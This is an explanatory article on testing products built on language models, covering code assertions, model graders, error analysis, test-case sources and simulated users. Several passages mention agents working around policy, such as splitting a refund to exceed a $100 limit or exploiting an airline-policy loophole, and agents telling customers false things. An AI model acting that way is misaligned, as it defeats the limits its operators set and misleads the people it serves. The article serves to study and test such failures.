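# Testing products built on language models: assertions, model graders and live experiments

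## What does it mean to evaluate a product built on a language model?

A large language model is a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to produce text in response to its input. Most people use one through a product. A bank's chat window, a tool that writes up medical consultations and a coding assistant may all send their requests to the same model, which a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic runs and sells access to. The application is the whole product under test. It includes the model, a prompt (the standing instructions sent with every request), records that the software looks up and passes along, tools the model can use to act on other systems, and a good deal of ordinary code. Evaluating the application means finding out how well all of these together do the product's job. Practitioners call the tests "evals".

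The word "evaluation" also covers benchmarks, which are public sets of tasks with fixed scoring that let anyone compare one model with another. MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, is a well-known one. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices*, a guide for developers, separates benchmarks from the tests that a team writes for its own application. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) calls the two "frontier" and "contextual" evals. A high benchmark score is some reason to pick a model, but it doesn't show whether a shop's assistant will quote the shop's returns policy correctly or refund the right order. People who build these products seem to use benchmarks mainly to choose a model. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 of them. Several looked at public leaderboards to shorten their list of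 candidate models, but none ran a full benchmark suite to test the product itself, and one described such suites as "bordering on useless".

### Why ordinary software tests fall short

A conventional test gives a function an input and compares the output with a known answer. When a test that passed yesterday fails today, a change to the code has usually introduced a bug.

A language model can give slightly different outputs for the same prompt even with its randomness setting at zero. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, attributes this to numerical effects in the hardware, details of how the software picks each word, and how the provider batches requests. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from January 2026, explains that each task therefore has its own success rate, perhaps 90% for one and 50% for another, so a task can pass on one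 run and fail on the next even if nothing has changed.

A single failure therefore proves little. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026), which studies regressions (losses of behaviour that used to work), notes that a new version can raise overall accuracy while getting wrong some cases that the old version got right. The overall score is also a poor guide, because it doesn't show which behaviour got worse. Following earlier work, the paper sorts test cases into groups of related requests and counts a release as failed if any group scores below a threshold, such as the previous version's score.

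Evaluation is also difficult because correct answers can be worded differently. "Your $38 is on its way back to your card" and "We have refunded your order in full" may both be right, but comparing the strings won't show that. Often nobody has written down what a good answer would be, and a short reply can suit one setting but be inadequate in another.

Changing a prompt is also risky because many separate behaviours depend on the same text. Commey tested two small open models, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, under five versions of a prompt, with 30 cases for each of three jobs: extracting structured data, answering from supplied documents with citations, and following instructions. Firmer instructions about the output format helped both models with extraction. But when Commey appended a block of generic rules to the user's message, the number of citation cases Qwen passed fell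 from 26 of 30 to 9. The size of that drop is weak evidence about a current product, because the models are small and now old, and Commey expanded the cases mechanically from a smaller hand-written set. Still, an edit that helps one behaviour can damage another, and a team that tests only the behaviour it meant to improve will miss the damage.

An application may also start to behave differently when its developers have changed nothing, because providers update their models, sometimes without a new version number.

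### One ticket, from message to refund

Suppose an online shop runs a support assistant that answers customers' tickets and can issue refunds of up to $100 without human approval. This example and all its numbers are invented.

A customer writes that the kettle in order 4417 arrived cracked and asks for the money back. The application adds this message to the prompt and sends both to the model. The model first outputs a tool call to check the customer's identity. A tool call is a short structured request that names a function and its arguments, which the application's code carries out. The code runs the check and returns the result to the model, which next requests the order record (one kettle, $38, delivered six days ago) and the returns policy (full refund for damaged goods within 30 days). The model then requests a refund of $38 on order 4417. After the payment system executes the refund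 and returns a confirmation, the model writes a reply telling the customer that the money is on its way. Engineers call an application in which the model selects its own steps and tools an agent.

A trace is the full record of the run, including the customer's message, every tool call and result, and the closing reply. The final state is what the shop's systems contain after the run ends. Anthropic illustrates the difference with a flight-booking agent whose last message says the flight is booked, when the evaluation should check whether the database contains a reservation. Similarly, if the support assistant promises a refund but the payments table doesn't contain one, the trace looks successful even though the customer hasn't received the money.

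To turn the episode into a test case, the team stores the customer's message, sets up a copy of the shop's database containing order 4417, and defines success as exactly one refund of $38, on that order, and a closed ticket. A test set is a maintained collection of such cases. Each attempt by the assistant at a case is a trial, and the team runs several because results vary. Suppose the assistant issues the correct refund in nine of ten trials, but in the other it demands a photograph that the policy does not require. The team then has to decide whether a 90% success rate is good enough.

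A grader is whatever scores a trial. Code can check the database for the refund, but a person or a second language model, working from written criteria, has to judge whether the reply was clear and treated the customer with the broken kettle decently. Anthropic also uses a refund as an example, this one for a frustrated customer, and applies several graders to the same trial. Code checks that the refund went through, that the ticket is resolved and that the conversation took at most ten turns. It also checks that the agent called the tools for verifying identity, refunding no more than $100 and sending a confirmation. A model grader scores the reply for empathy, clear explanation and agreement with the policy text.

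The guide generally advises grading the result rather than the steps the agent took, because agents often find valid approaches that the test's designers did not foresee. Refunds need an exception, because a refund that skipped the identity check can leave the same row in the payments table as a proper one, and only the trace shows the difference. According to OpenAI's *Trace grading*, traces also give a team more information than black-box tests about why an agent succeeded or failed.

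### Husain's three levels

A team that has all these graders still has to decide which to run, and when. In March 2024, Hamel Husain, an independent consultant, proposed a simple ordering in *Your AI Product Needs Evals* (Husain, 2024). The article was prompted by problems with Lucy, an assistant that the software company Rechat had built for estate agents, who could ask it to find listings, manage contacts or book appointments instead of clicking through menus. Changing the prompt improved Lucy quickly at first, but progress stalled as it took on more tasks. Husain lists three symptoms. Fixing one failure led to others. The developers had little idea how well Lucy did across its tasks beyond informal tries, which practitioners call "vibe checks". The prompts had grown long and unwieldy with instructions for special cases. These symptoms plausibly made one another worse, since each fix added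 text to a prompt that other behaviours also depended on, and no test would show which behaviours had suffered.

Husain's solution was to put evaluation at the centre of the work, at three levels. Level 1 consists of assertions, which are code checks that an output or a resulting state has a definite property. Rechat accumulated hundreds of them. At level 2, people and models use logged traces to grade what code cannot. Level 3 is the live experiment, or A/B test, which compares versions of the product on real users. Each level costs more than the one before, so Husain runs the higher levels less often. He often runs level 1 on every code change, level 2 on a regular schedule, and level 3 only after significant product changes. The makers of a young product can put off level 3 until they are satisfied that the product is ready for real users.

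Commey gives rough figures that fit this ordering. Scoring a thousand outputs by exact comparison in code takes seconds and costs about a cent. A model grader takes hours and costs $10 to $50, and people take days and cost more than $1,000. The main drawbacks of a live experiment are that it takes days or weeks and exposes real customers to a version that may be worse.

Husain advises that, contrary to normal engineering habit, the tests need not all pass. The pass rate is a product decision that depends on which failures a company will tolerate. For the support assistant, a 90% pass rate might be acceptable for a warm tone but disastrous for refunding the right customer. Anthropic has since refined the point by separating regression tests from capability tests. Regression tests cover what the agent can already do and should pass nearly every time. Capability tests cover what it still struggles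 with, so they should start with a low pass rate. Once the agent passes a capability test reliably, that test can move into the regression set.

The more recent guidance keeps Husain's methods but regroups them.

| Method | Husain, 2024 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assertions in code | Every code change | Every change to the agent and every model upgrade |
| Model graders | On a regular schedule | In the same automated runs as the assertions, after calibration against people |
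| Human grading | On a regular schedule | Weekly reading of sampled traces; formal studies to calibrate model graders or judge subjective outputs |
| Live experiments | After significant product changes | For significant changes, once there is enough traffic |

The main shift is that model graders, which used to run periodically, now run with every change. Anthropic also treats production monitoring (tracking errors and other measures in the live system) and user complaints and ratings as separate categories. OpenAI similarly divides graders into numerical metrics, people and models, and it also recommends running tests on every change. It tells business readers that, for public-facing products, evals complement A/B tests but do not replace them.

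OpenAI's tooling has also moved towards ordinary software practice. In June 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it was winding down its hosted Evals product and recommended Promptfoo, an open-source program whose tests can be stored in a file alongside the application's code and run automatically when that code changes. The shutdown is scheduled for November 30, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Working with evals*.

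Besides Husain's three levels, evaluation can be divided into offline and online. Offline evaluation tests the product on prepared or recorded inputs, without exposing users to the new version. Husain's first two levels are mostly offline. Online evaluation uses the product's real traffic, though writers use the term loosely. Commey counts both production monitoring and A/B tests as online, while some vendors mean only the automatic scoring of live conversations. Scoring live conversations shows how the current version is doing this week, but if the score rises after a release, the cause may be the new prompt or it may be that customers brought easier problems. An A/B test can distinguish between these causes because it assigns users to versions at random over the same period.

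### What teams do in practice

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of practice in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom described a system in production or in a pilot. Every question was optional, and only 31 of the 86 answered the one about evaluation methods. Of these, 23 (74%) relied on people to check outputs, 16 (52%) used model graders and 13 (42%) used rules in code, with more than one answer allowed. The difference between the first two groups is only seven respondents. The first group also includes both teams whose experts grade outputs during development and teams whose engineers approve each action of a live agent before it happens, which is supervision more than testing.

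Not all the teams interviewed climbed Husain's levels in order. Fifteen of the 20 had no curated set of tasks with expected outputs, and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. Some had practical reasons. In regulated fields, where public data are scarce, collecting and labelling cases took months. One company customised its agent for each client and found that no standard set would fit. Of the five teams that did build a set, four assembled it from material they already had, such as logs and support tickets. Pan and colleagues warn that their sample is skewed towards their own professional networks, and that the figures are not fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

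LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* reports a larger survey, with 1,340 responses from late November and early December 2025. Customer service was the most common main use of agents, at 26.5%. Of the respondents, 52.4% ran offline evaluations on test sets and 37.3% ran online evaluations, which LangChain defines as monitoring live performance. 29.5% did no evaluation, compared with 22.8% of those with agents in production. Among organisations that did evaluate, 59.8% used human review and 53.3% used model graders. LangChain sells tools for building and testing agents, and 63% of its respondents worked in technology, so the true rates across all industries may well be lower.

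Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, read the code of 157 open-source agent projects instead of relying on self-reports. They found conventional software tests in 87.3% of the projects, and anything resembling an evaluation, a benchmark or a deliberate attack on the agent in 49.7%. This count is generous, because a test file in a repository may be poor or long disused. Even so, two very different methods put the share of teams with some offline evaluation of the agent's behaviour at around half.

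It is harder to trace how the use of model graders has changed over time. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025. Only three used model graders, while 12 began with vibe checks and 17 collected feedback from users. This sample is not comparable with those behind the 52% and 53% from later that year, because the interviewers had set out to study people without dedicated evaluation infrastructure. The difference is therefore not reliable evidence of rapid growth. None of these sources gives a usable count of randomised live experiments.

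Several of the interviewed practitioners had collected evaluation data but could not use it to improve their products, because they had no way to tell whether a failure came from the prompt, the retrieved documents or the model itself.

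## Which properties can be checked with code?

Code can check any property that someone can state exactly. A failed assertion shows which property the output lacked, so it narrows the search for the cause. Stating the property is the hard part, because the check has to catch bad outputs without rejecting good ones.

### From the format of a reply to the state of a database

The simplest assertions check format. If an application needs its model to produce JSON, a text format that stores data in named fields, code can confirm that the output parses and matches the schema, which lists the required fields and their types. This catches a refund amount of "thirty-eight dollars" where the payment system needs a number, but it doesn't check whether $38 is the right amount.

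String checks look for text that must or must not appear. Lucy, the estate agents' assistant from Husain's article, received database records containing UUIDs, long identifiers that users should never see. The prompt told the model to leave them out. Husain describes a test that searches each message for the UUID's fixed pattern of digits, letters and hyphens, and fails the message if it finds one. The check is reliable because the pattern is distinctive. A string check can't test an instruction such as "stay on topic", because there is no pattern to search for.

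Code should compare numbers within a tolerance, since a string comparison treats 96.12 and 96.125 as different answers. The right tolerance depends on the quantity. A scientific result may vary in the third digit, but a refund should match to the cent. Code can also count results. Lucy's listing finder turned requests, such as one for homes in San Jose with more than three bedrooms and under $2 million, into database queries. Rechat tested it with requests that should match one listing, several or none. The assertions checked only the length of the returned list, so a query that returned one wrong house would have passed the test for a single match.

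Assertions on tool calls check the trace. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026), a Google article for developers, gives the example of a test that asks an agent about the weather in Mountain View and fails unless the agent calls the web search tool. The reply alone might look fine even without a search, because a model can guess plausible weather from memory. For a refund, code would also check the tool call's arguments, such as the order number and the amount.

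State checks inspect what the agent changed rather than what it said. Rechat tested Lucy's contact feature by asking it to create a contact, then asking it to look that contact up. If the lookup didn't return exactly one result, one of the two steps had failed. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) introduces Thinkingbox, a business-workflow benchmark that compares the whole database with the expected one and lists the fields that differ. This exposes errors such as a refund on the wrong item or a duplicate ticket, even when the closing message reads well. For 30 of its cases, the benchmark adds a yes-or-no question about the final reply, because the database can't show whether the agent told the customer what it had to.

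### Four assertions for the refund assistant

For the invented case of the cracked kettle, the shop's team might write the code below. They would also have to write the small functions it uses, such as `dollar_amounts`.

```python
# 1. The reply exposes no internal identifier.
assert not re.search(UUID_PATTERN, reply)

# 2. Any dollar amount in the reply equals the refund.
assert all(abs(x - 38.00) < 0.005 for x in dollar_amounts(reply))

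# 3. A successful identity check precedes every refund call.
assert all(verified_before(call, trace) for call in refund_calls(trace))

# 4. The database holds exactly one refund, and the ticket is closed.
assert refunds(db) == [(4417, 38.00)] and ticket(db).status == "closed"
```

Only the fourth assertion requires the assistant to do its job. An assistant that never issued a refund could pass the first three, because it would expose no identifier, could avoid mentioning amounts and would make no refund calls for the third assertion to check.

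The second assertion accepts "We have refunded your order in full", which mentions no amount, but it wrongly fails a correct reply that adds that delivery is free on orders over $50. The team could check only amounts near the word "refund", though that rule would have exceptions too. The fourth assertion is stricter than a limit on each call. On a $150 order, an agent could exceed the $100 limit by issuing two refunds of $75. Each call would pass a check on its own amount, and only the total in the database would show the problem.

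Suites of small behavioural tests predate products built on language models. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing language software that arranges tests in a grid. The rows are abilities, such as handling negation or names, and the columns are three types of test. A minimum functionality test uses simple cases with known answers. An invariance test checks that the output stays the same after a change that should not matter, and a directional test checks that a change shifts the output in the expected direction. A commercial system for classifying opinions as positive or negative failed 76.4% of one set of simple negation tests, and changing a place name changed its classification in 20.8% of cases. In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many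 bugs.

The same types of test work for the support assistant. Changing the customer's name should not change the refund, but changing the delivery date from six days ago to sixty should make the assistant refuse it. Invariance tests, such as the name change, take little work to write because nobody has to supply the right answer, though the team still has to run each version several times.

### Where assertions run

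Husain advises running assertions on every code change, so they need to be fast and cheap. The checks usually are, but running an agent means paying for model calls and waiting for them. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) replaces the model with a mock, which returns prepared responses immediately and at no cost. Gupta (2026), in *AgentTrustCI*, replays recorded traces and checks which tools the agent used, in what order, and whether the tools' results support its answer. The combined checks got all 55 synthetic cases right, while each kind of check alone got 35 right. But Gupta had planted ten faults for each kind to find, so the result shows little more than that the checks work as designed.

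Mocks and replays test the code around the model. They don't run the model, so they can't test how a new prompt changes its behaviour. The team needs fresh trials to test that. Mullen and Gunderman advise against blocking a code change because of a single noisy run, and recommend running batches and tracking the pass rate over time.

An assertion can also filter live outputs by holding back a reply or stopping a tool call. The fourth assertion above can't run this way, because no one has written down the right answer to a ticket that has just arrived. The first can run unchanged, and the second can use the amount the payment system confirmed in place of $38. The third is most useful if it runs before the payment system acts, when it can still block the refund. In *interwhen* (2026), a model reads a written policy and produces both the checking code and a map of when each check should run.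 One such check looks at where a refund is going, and runs when the agent calls the tool that cancels an order. *AgentLTL* (2026) uses a single language for rules about the order of tool calls, so a team can apply the same rule in offline tests and to the live agent.

The third place for an assertion is a retry loop, which returns the error to the model and asks it to try again. *DSPy Assertions* (2023) added this to DSPy, an open-source framework for programs that chain several model calls. A hard assertion stopped the program if the retries ran out, whereas a soft one let it continue. In four text-generation case studies, outputs followed the stated rules better when the program used assertions. Models have improved a great deal since 2023, so current ones probably benefit less, at least on formatting. According to DSPy's *Output Refinement*, two modules, BestOfN and Refine, replaced the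 original assertions as of version 2.6. BestOfN tries up to N times and keeps the first output that scores above a threshold, or the best one if none does. Refine also generates feedback after a failed attempt and passes it to the next.

Retrying is safer for text than for actions. The application can discard a badly formatted reply, but repeating a run that has already issued a refund may issue it twice. The team should also record failures on the first attempt. Otherwise, the only sign that a prompt has become worse will be a larger bill for model calls.

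### What pass rate to require

Husain's point is that the pass rate is a product decision. Suppose the shop handles 1,000 refund tickets a day and an assertion passes 99% of the time, leaving ten failures a day. Ten messages with exposed identifiers would look slightly odd to customers, but ten refunds issued without an identity check could go to fraudsters. How far the shop should go to prevent either failure also depends on the cost of preventing it.

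Some rules must never be broken, and it is a mistake to rely on the model to follow them. The shop can write its refund tool to reject any call without a verified identity. The pass rate on the third assertion then measures how often the model attempts a forbidden refund. That is still useful to know, but a failure is much less alarming because the tool blocks the refund.

Anthropic describes three ways to combine several graders: require all of them to pass, require a weighted score above a threshold, or mix the two. A mix would suit the support assistant, with the identity and database checks required and the rest weighted. Anthropic also recommends partial credit on tasks with several parts, since an agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately. Partial credit helps developers see progress, but in this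 case the customer still hasn't received the $38 refund.

### Generating assertions automatically

Deciding what to assert often takes more thought than writing the code. In *SPADE*, Shankar, Li and colleagues (2024) looked for assertions in the edits developers make to their prompts. A developer who adds "don't mention the user's race" has probably seen an output that did. The researchers classified the edits to the prompts of 19 applications, each with three to 11 versions. Their system, SPADE, gives each edit to GPT-4, which proposes criteria and then writes Python functions to test them. Some of these functions send a question to a model, so they are small model graders. Others were too crude. For an instruction to avoid unrelated ideas, GPT-4 wrote code that searched the reply for words such as "unrelated".

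SPADE generated between 15 and 106 candidate functions for each of nine applications, too many to use. The researchers labelled about 75 outputs per application as good or bad, then used an optimiser to search for a small set of functions that together caught at least 60% of the bad outputs and wrongly failed at most 25% of the good ones. The version that worked best with so few labels was also designed to keep functions that might catch faults missing from the sample.

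False alarms accumulate, so it is important to judge the set as a whole. For an application that suggested outfits, 67 functions each met the 25% limit but together failed 88% of the good outputs. Even if each of 67 independent checks wrongly failed only 3% of good outputs, about 87% of good outputs (1 − 0.97^67) would fail at least one check. SPADE reduced the set to 40 functions and the false failures to 22%, but the share of bad outputs caught also fell, from 97% to 62%.

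When each function that broke the limit alone was dropped, false failures averaged about 32% across the nine applications, and 56% of the candidate functions were kept. The paper's method lowered these averages to 10% and 42%. The paper reports these as reductions of 21% and 14%, but they are percentage points. The researchers chose and scored the functions on the same labelled outputs, so performance on new outputs would probably be worse.

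*PROMPTEVALS* (Vir, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) works on a larger scale but doesn't turn its criteria into code. GPT-4o wrote criteria for 2,087 prompts from a public collection run by LangChain, then added any it had missed and removed the bad ones, which left 12,623 criteria. For a prompt that asks for a financial summary, "no more than five highlights" is a good criterion, while "specific and not overly broad" is too vague to measure. Two small models, fine-tuned on part of this dataset, produced lists that scored about 0.82 for similarity of meaning to the reference lists, compared with 0.68 for GPT-4o in a single attempt. The small models' advantage is less impressive than it looks, because they had been trained to imitate the reference lists, which GPT-4o had written in three passes. The score also doesn't measure whether the criteria would catch real failures.

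*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find errors in checks written by a model. Given a procedural manual and a list of an agent's tools, a model writes test scenarios with checks on the trace, such as "the agent must look up the stock before assigning a warehouse picker". Separately, it writes a formal description of what the manual permits. A solver, a program that searches for solutions to logical constraints, then looks for a sequence of tool calls that satisfies the checks but breaks the manual's rules. If it finds one, either the checks or the description must be wrong, and the model repairs them. A second search looks for checks that are too strict. Of 703 generated cases in six domains, 285 entered the final benchmark, with no human repairs. The solver can't catch a misreading of the manual that occurs in both the checks and the description, although the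 researchers found no such case when they inspected the tests that had passed.

Generated programs may also replace model graders for some tasks. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, Agichtein (2026) had a model turn written guidelines for judging search results into programs that use word matching, standard language-processing tools and statistics over the whole set of results. On three collections, these programs agreed with trained human assessors about as well as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did as a grader. Search relevance suits this approach because words shared by the query and a result are informative and there are many results to compare. The same approach probably could not tell a kind reply from a curt one.

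### When the check is wrong

A low score can come from a bad grader. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce the results of published research. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader had rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made an exact match impossible. After Anthropic fixed the bugs and gave the model a less constrained scaffold (the software that runs it as an agent), it scored 95%. The 53-point rise reflects both the grading fixes and the new scaffold.

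An exact check can also reject a solution that its designer didn't anticipate. On a flight-booking task in τ2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. It failed the test as written. Anthropic considers its solution better for the customer, but the airline might disagree. Similarly, if the shop's assistant got around a $100 limit by issuing two $75 refunds, the customer would be pleased, but the shop would still want it to fail the test. Before changing such a check, a team has to decide whether the check should enforce the policy's wording or its purpose.

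False passes are harder to notice than false failures, because few people investigate a pass. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) examined τ-bench, the predecessor of τ2-bench. To compute the expected result, τ-bench's grader resets the database and runs a reference solution on it, but it never restores the agent's version. The benchmark's own runner avoids this problem by recording the agent's result first. Chen's software scored each run again after it had ended, so it treated the reference solution's data as the agent's. When Chen replayed the agents' tool calls on a clean database, the success rate across 4,320 runs fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The correction lowered each agent's score by 24 to 34 points and changed which agent ranked first.

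Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for every task and confirming that it passes all the graders. This would have exposed the rounding error in CORE-Bench, but not the fault that Chen describes, since the reference solution would have passed there too. A team also needs to confirm that runs it knows to be wrong are failed by the graders, such as a run in which the agent does nothing. Chen planted seven classes of defect in the grading software to test whether a suite of checks would detect them. The suite caught most, but no check detected a numerical comparison that was too lenient, so a person should review the tolerances.

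### When the path matters

Mullen and Gunderman partly share Anthropic's preference for grading the result rather than the steps. They keep strict checks for simple tasks with one good solution, but recommend checking the outcome of complex tasks.

Outcome checks miss a great deal, however. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined runs that τ-bench had counted as successes by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral Large 3. Depending on the model and the domain, between 27% and 78% of these runs contained a violation, such as breaking a policy or telling the customer something false. GPT-5 made most of these judgements, so the exact shares depend on its accuracy. Many of the violations were in what the agent said, which is hard to check with code.

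A test should check the order of steps when the policy requires it, usually because one step authorizes the next or because an action is hard to undo. Both reasons apply to checking a customer's identity before issuing a refund. Even then, the assertion need not specify the whole path. The third assertion above requires only that one call come before another, so the agent can still look up the customer's purchase first, consult the returns policy twice or ask the customer a question in between.

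These checks also help developers find out why a run failed. When Anand and colleagues ran six models on their benchmark, 76% of the 10,895 failed checks were cases where the agent had never made a required call with the expected arguments. Weaker models often changed data before looking anything up. Checking the final database would have shown that these runs failed, but knowing which call was missing gives a developer a place to start.

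## Where should the test cases come from?

A team can write checks only for failures it knows about. It can find others through error analysis, in which people read a sample of traces, sort the failures into types and count them.

### Error analysis

The team first draws traces at random from recent runs so that it can estimate how common each failure is, which it can't do from complaints. Someone who knows the product reads each trace and writes a plain note on the first thing that went wrong, because later errors often follow from it. For example, if the assistant looks up the wrong order, it will probably also refund the wrong amount and send a misleading reply. The reader then groups similar notes into failure types and counts the traces in each. Social scientists call the note-writing open coding and the grouping axial coding.

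*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of hidden failures in code repaired by agents, followed a similar procedure and stopped when two consecutive batches of 50 traces produced no new type of failure. Husain's looser rule, which the programmer Simon Willison (2024) singled out on his blog, is to keep reading until you feel you have stopped learning.

A model assigned to read the traces may miss problems. In the interview *How to Master AI Evals*, Shreya Shankar describes class demonstrations in which ChatGPT, asked whether the assistant in a trace was correct, says yes and misses the problems. Current models would probably do better, especially if they are given the policy. *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis* (2025) reports an objection that applies even if the model is accurate. Groups of researchers discussed using models for this kind of coding, and two groups argued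 that people who skip the manual step never become familiar with their data.

Suppose the shop's team reads 100 of the support assistant's traces and finds a failure in 38. These counts are invented.

| First failure in the trace | Traces | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds the whole order when one item was damaged | 12 | The shop loses money |
| Demands a photograph that the policy does not require | 11 | The customer waits |
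| Answers only one of two questions | 9 | The customer writes again |
| Promises a refund but issues none | 4 | The customer goes unpaid |
| Requests a refund before checking identity | 2 | A fraudster could collect |

The team should weigh each count by how much harm the failure does. Skipped identity checks are the rarest type, but the team should write test cases for them straight away. The most common type needs several cases because orders differ. One might contain two different items, another two of the same item, and a third a discount spread over everything. The photograph problem may just come from a stray line in the prompt. If so, the team can delete the line and keep one test case to catch the problem if it returns.

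### Five sources of cases

| Source | Coverage | Realism | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| User complaints | Failures that users notice and resent | High | Users have already suffered the failure |
| Sampled traffic | Common requests, few rare ones | High | Reading, labelling and removing personal data |
| Experts' edge cases | Rare situations that someone can foresee | Depends on the writer | Experts' time |
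| Model-generated inputs | Any gap the team can describe | Often too long and tidy | Checking the expected answers |
| Simulated users | Conversations with many turns | Differs between simulators | Model calls, and a comparison with real people |

Anthropic advises starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures in the bug tracker and the support queue. A set that small is enough early on, when most changes have large effects. But few customers will report that the shop refunded them too much, so the most common failure in the table above might never reach the support queue.

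Experts can write cases that look alike but need different treatment. Commey gives the example of one customer who returns an item because it is damaged and another who returns one after changing their mind. An assistant that reacts only to the word "return" will get one of them wrong.

Models can write inputs in bulk. For Lucy, the estate agents' assistant, Husain asked GPT-4 for 50 different instructions an agent might give for creating a contact. But invented requests tend to be longer and tidier than real ones. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) compared 1,000 real queries to a Danish search assistant with three synthetic sets of the same size. Only 21% of the real queries were well-formed sentences, and 8.8% were a single word. Even in the synthetic set written as keywords, only 0.2% were a single word. People who invent queries may also make them too long. In *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated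 Variety?* (2026), 47.3% of live shopping searches had at most two words, compared with under 1% of the synthetic queries and under 1% of a human-written reference set.

Synthetic questions can also be too easy, because when a model writes questions from a set of documents, the documents contain the answers. Questions generated from the shop's returns policy, for example, would never include "where is my parcel?" *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compared questions generated from documents with ones that people had supplied in a survey, mostly about matters such as class schedules and exam deadlines. Nearly half of the survey questions needed live data or a refusal. The survey questions also clustered on a few pages, so a system that always returned the same five pages would have found the right one for 54.5% of them, but for only 23.3% of the synthetic questions.

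Real examples seem to help a model write realistic test cases. *Can Retrievers Find the Same Paper from Different Aspects?* (2026) generated searches for scientific papers using human-written queries as examples. In blind comparisons, judges found them about as realistic as human queries, whereas queries a model wrote without examples were too specific and formal. In *DS@GT at TREC TOT 2025* (2026), generated descriptions of half-remembered things gave search results close to those for the original queries, with one exception. Such descriptions are usually long, which may make them easier for a model to imitate than a two-word search.

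### Simulated users

Recorded conversations, unlike single questions, can stop working as test cases when the assistant changes. If the new version asks for an order number where the old one asked for a photograph, the customer's recorded reply no longer fits. A simulated user, a second model playing the customer, can respond to whatever the assistant says.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested how well simulated customers stand in for people. They had 451 people role-play the 165 tasks in τ-bench with the same agent that 31 simulators faced. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people, but its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with one. The simulators tended to be polite and to supply all the details at once. Only 1% of GPT-4o's turns as a customer were short, compared with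 29% of people's. In a small trial, a prompt that asked for more humanlike behaviour made one simulator less like people overall.

The choice of simulator also affects the score. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), the same agent succeeded on 67.0% of retail tasks when one model played the customer and 75.9% when another did. People in four countries also tried 18 of the tasks. Among the American participants, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulation predicted the second group's results less accurately. The paper also reports that simulation made the hardest tasks look harder than they were and some moderate ones look easier. Part of that pattern is probably an artefact, because the paper defined difficulty by success in only five simulated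 runs, and an agent that fails a task five times through bad luck will tend to do better on it next time.

Simulated customers can also object at the wrong times. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) studied real chatbot conversations in which the assistant had either challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. The main GPT-based simulator pushed back 27.1% of the time in both situations, and its responses depended mostly on whether the assistant was right. Another GPT-based simulator and two Claude models came closer to real users. If the shop's simulated customers objected mainly when the assistant was wrong, they would be a poor test of whether the assistant gives in to insistent but mistaken customers.

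Some simulated users approve work too easily. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes one that called an agent's work "perfect" even though the image files it had asked for did not exist. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulated decisions with real purchases and found that the simulations were distorted mainly for customers whose real decision was not to buy.

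Training on real conversations can make simulators more lifelike. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) at the telecoms company Orange fine-tuned small models on about 88,000 support chats. Human judges found the best model's conversations almost as realistic as real ones, and far more realistic than those from GPT-4o-mini, an older general model that was only prompted. But a trained classifier could still tell the best model's conversations from real ones with 97.7% accuracy.

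An unrealistic simulator may still rank versions of a product correctly. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) used simulated customers to study a support agent at the bank Nubank. Two of the co-authors work for the company that made the simulator. The customer wrote at most 50 words in total in 89.0% of real conversations but in only 22.4% of simulated ones. Even so, of the four versions tested, the same one scored best and the same one scored worst in both real and simulated conversations, and the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.74. With only four versions, unrelated scores would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about a quarter of the time. A simpler simulator ranked the best version last.

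Nubank could generate 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes, so simulation is a quick way to find failures and discard weak candidates. But the simulator invented the results of many tool calls, so the tests did not cover the bank's own systems. Simulated success rates are also poor estimates of real ones. Zhou and colleagues recommend having people complete a smaller selection of easy and hard tasks, to check whether the agents rank in the same order as they did in simulation.

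### What makes a case usable

Anthropic considers a task good if two experts would independently agree on whether an attempt passed. Suppose a customer wants a refund because a mug arrived with a faint mark in the glaze. If one support manager calls that damage and another does not, the shop needs to clarify its policy before testing the assistant on it.

The task also has to state everything the grader will check. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, found tasks that required a script but didn't specify where to save it, even though the tests checked for it in one place. Writing a reference solution shows that a task is at least possible. Anthropic adds that if a leading model fails a task every time over many trials, the task is more likely to be broken than too hard.

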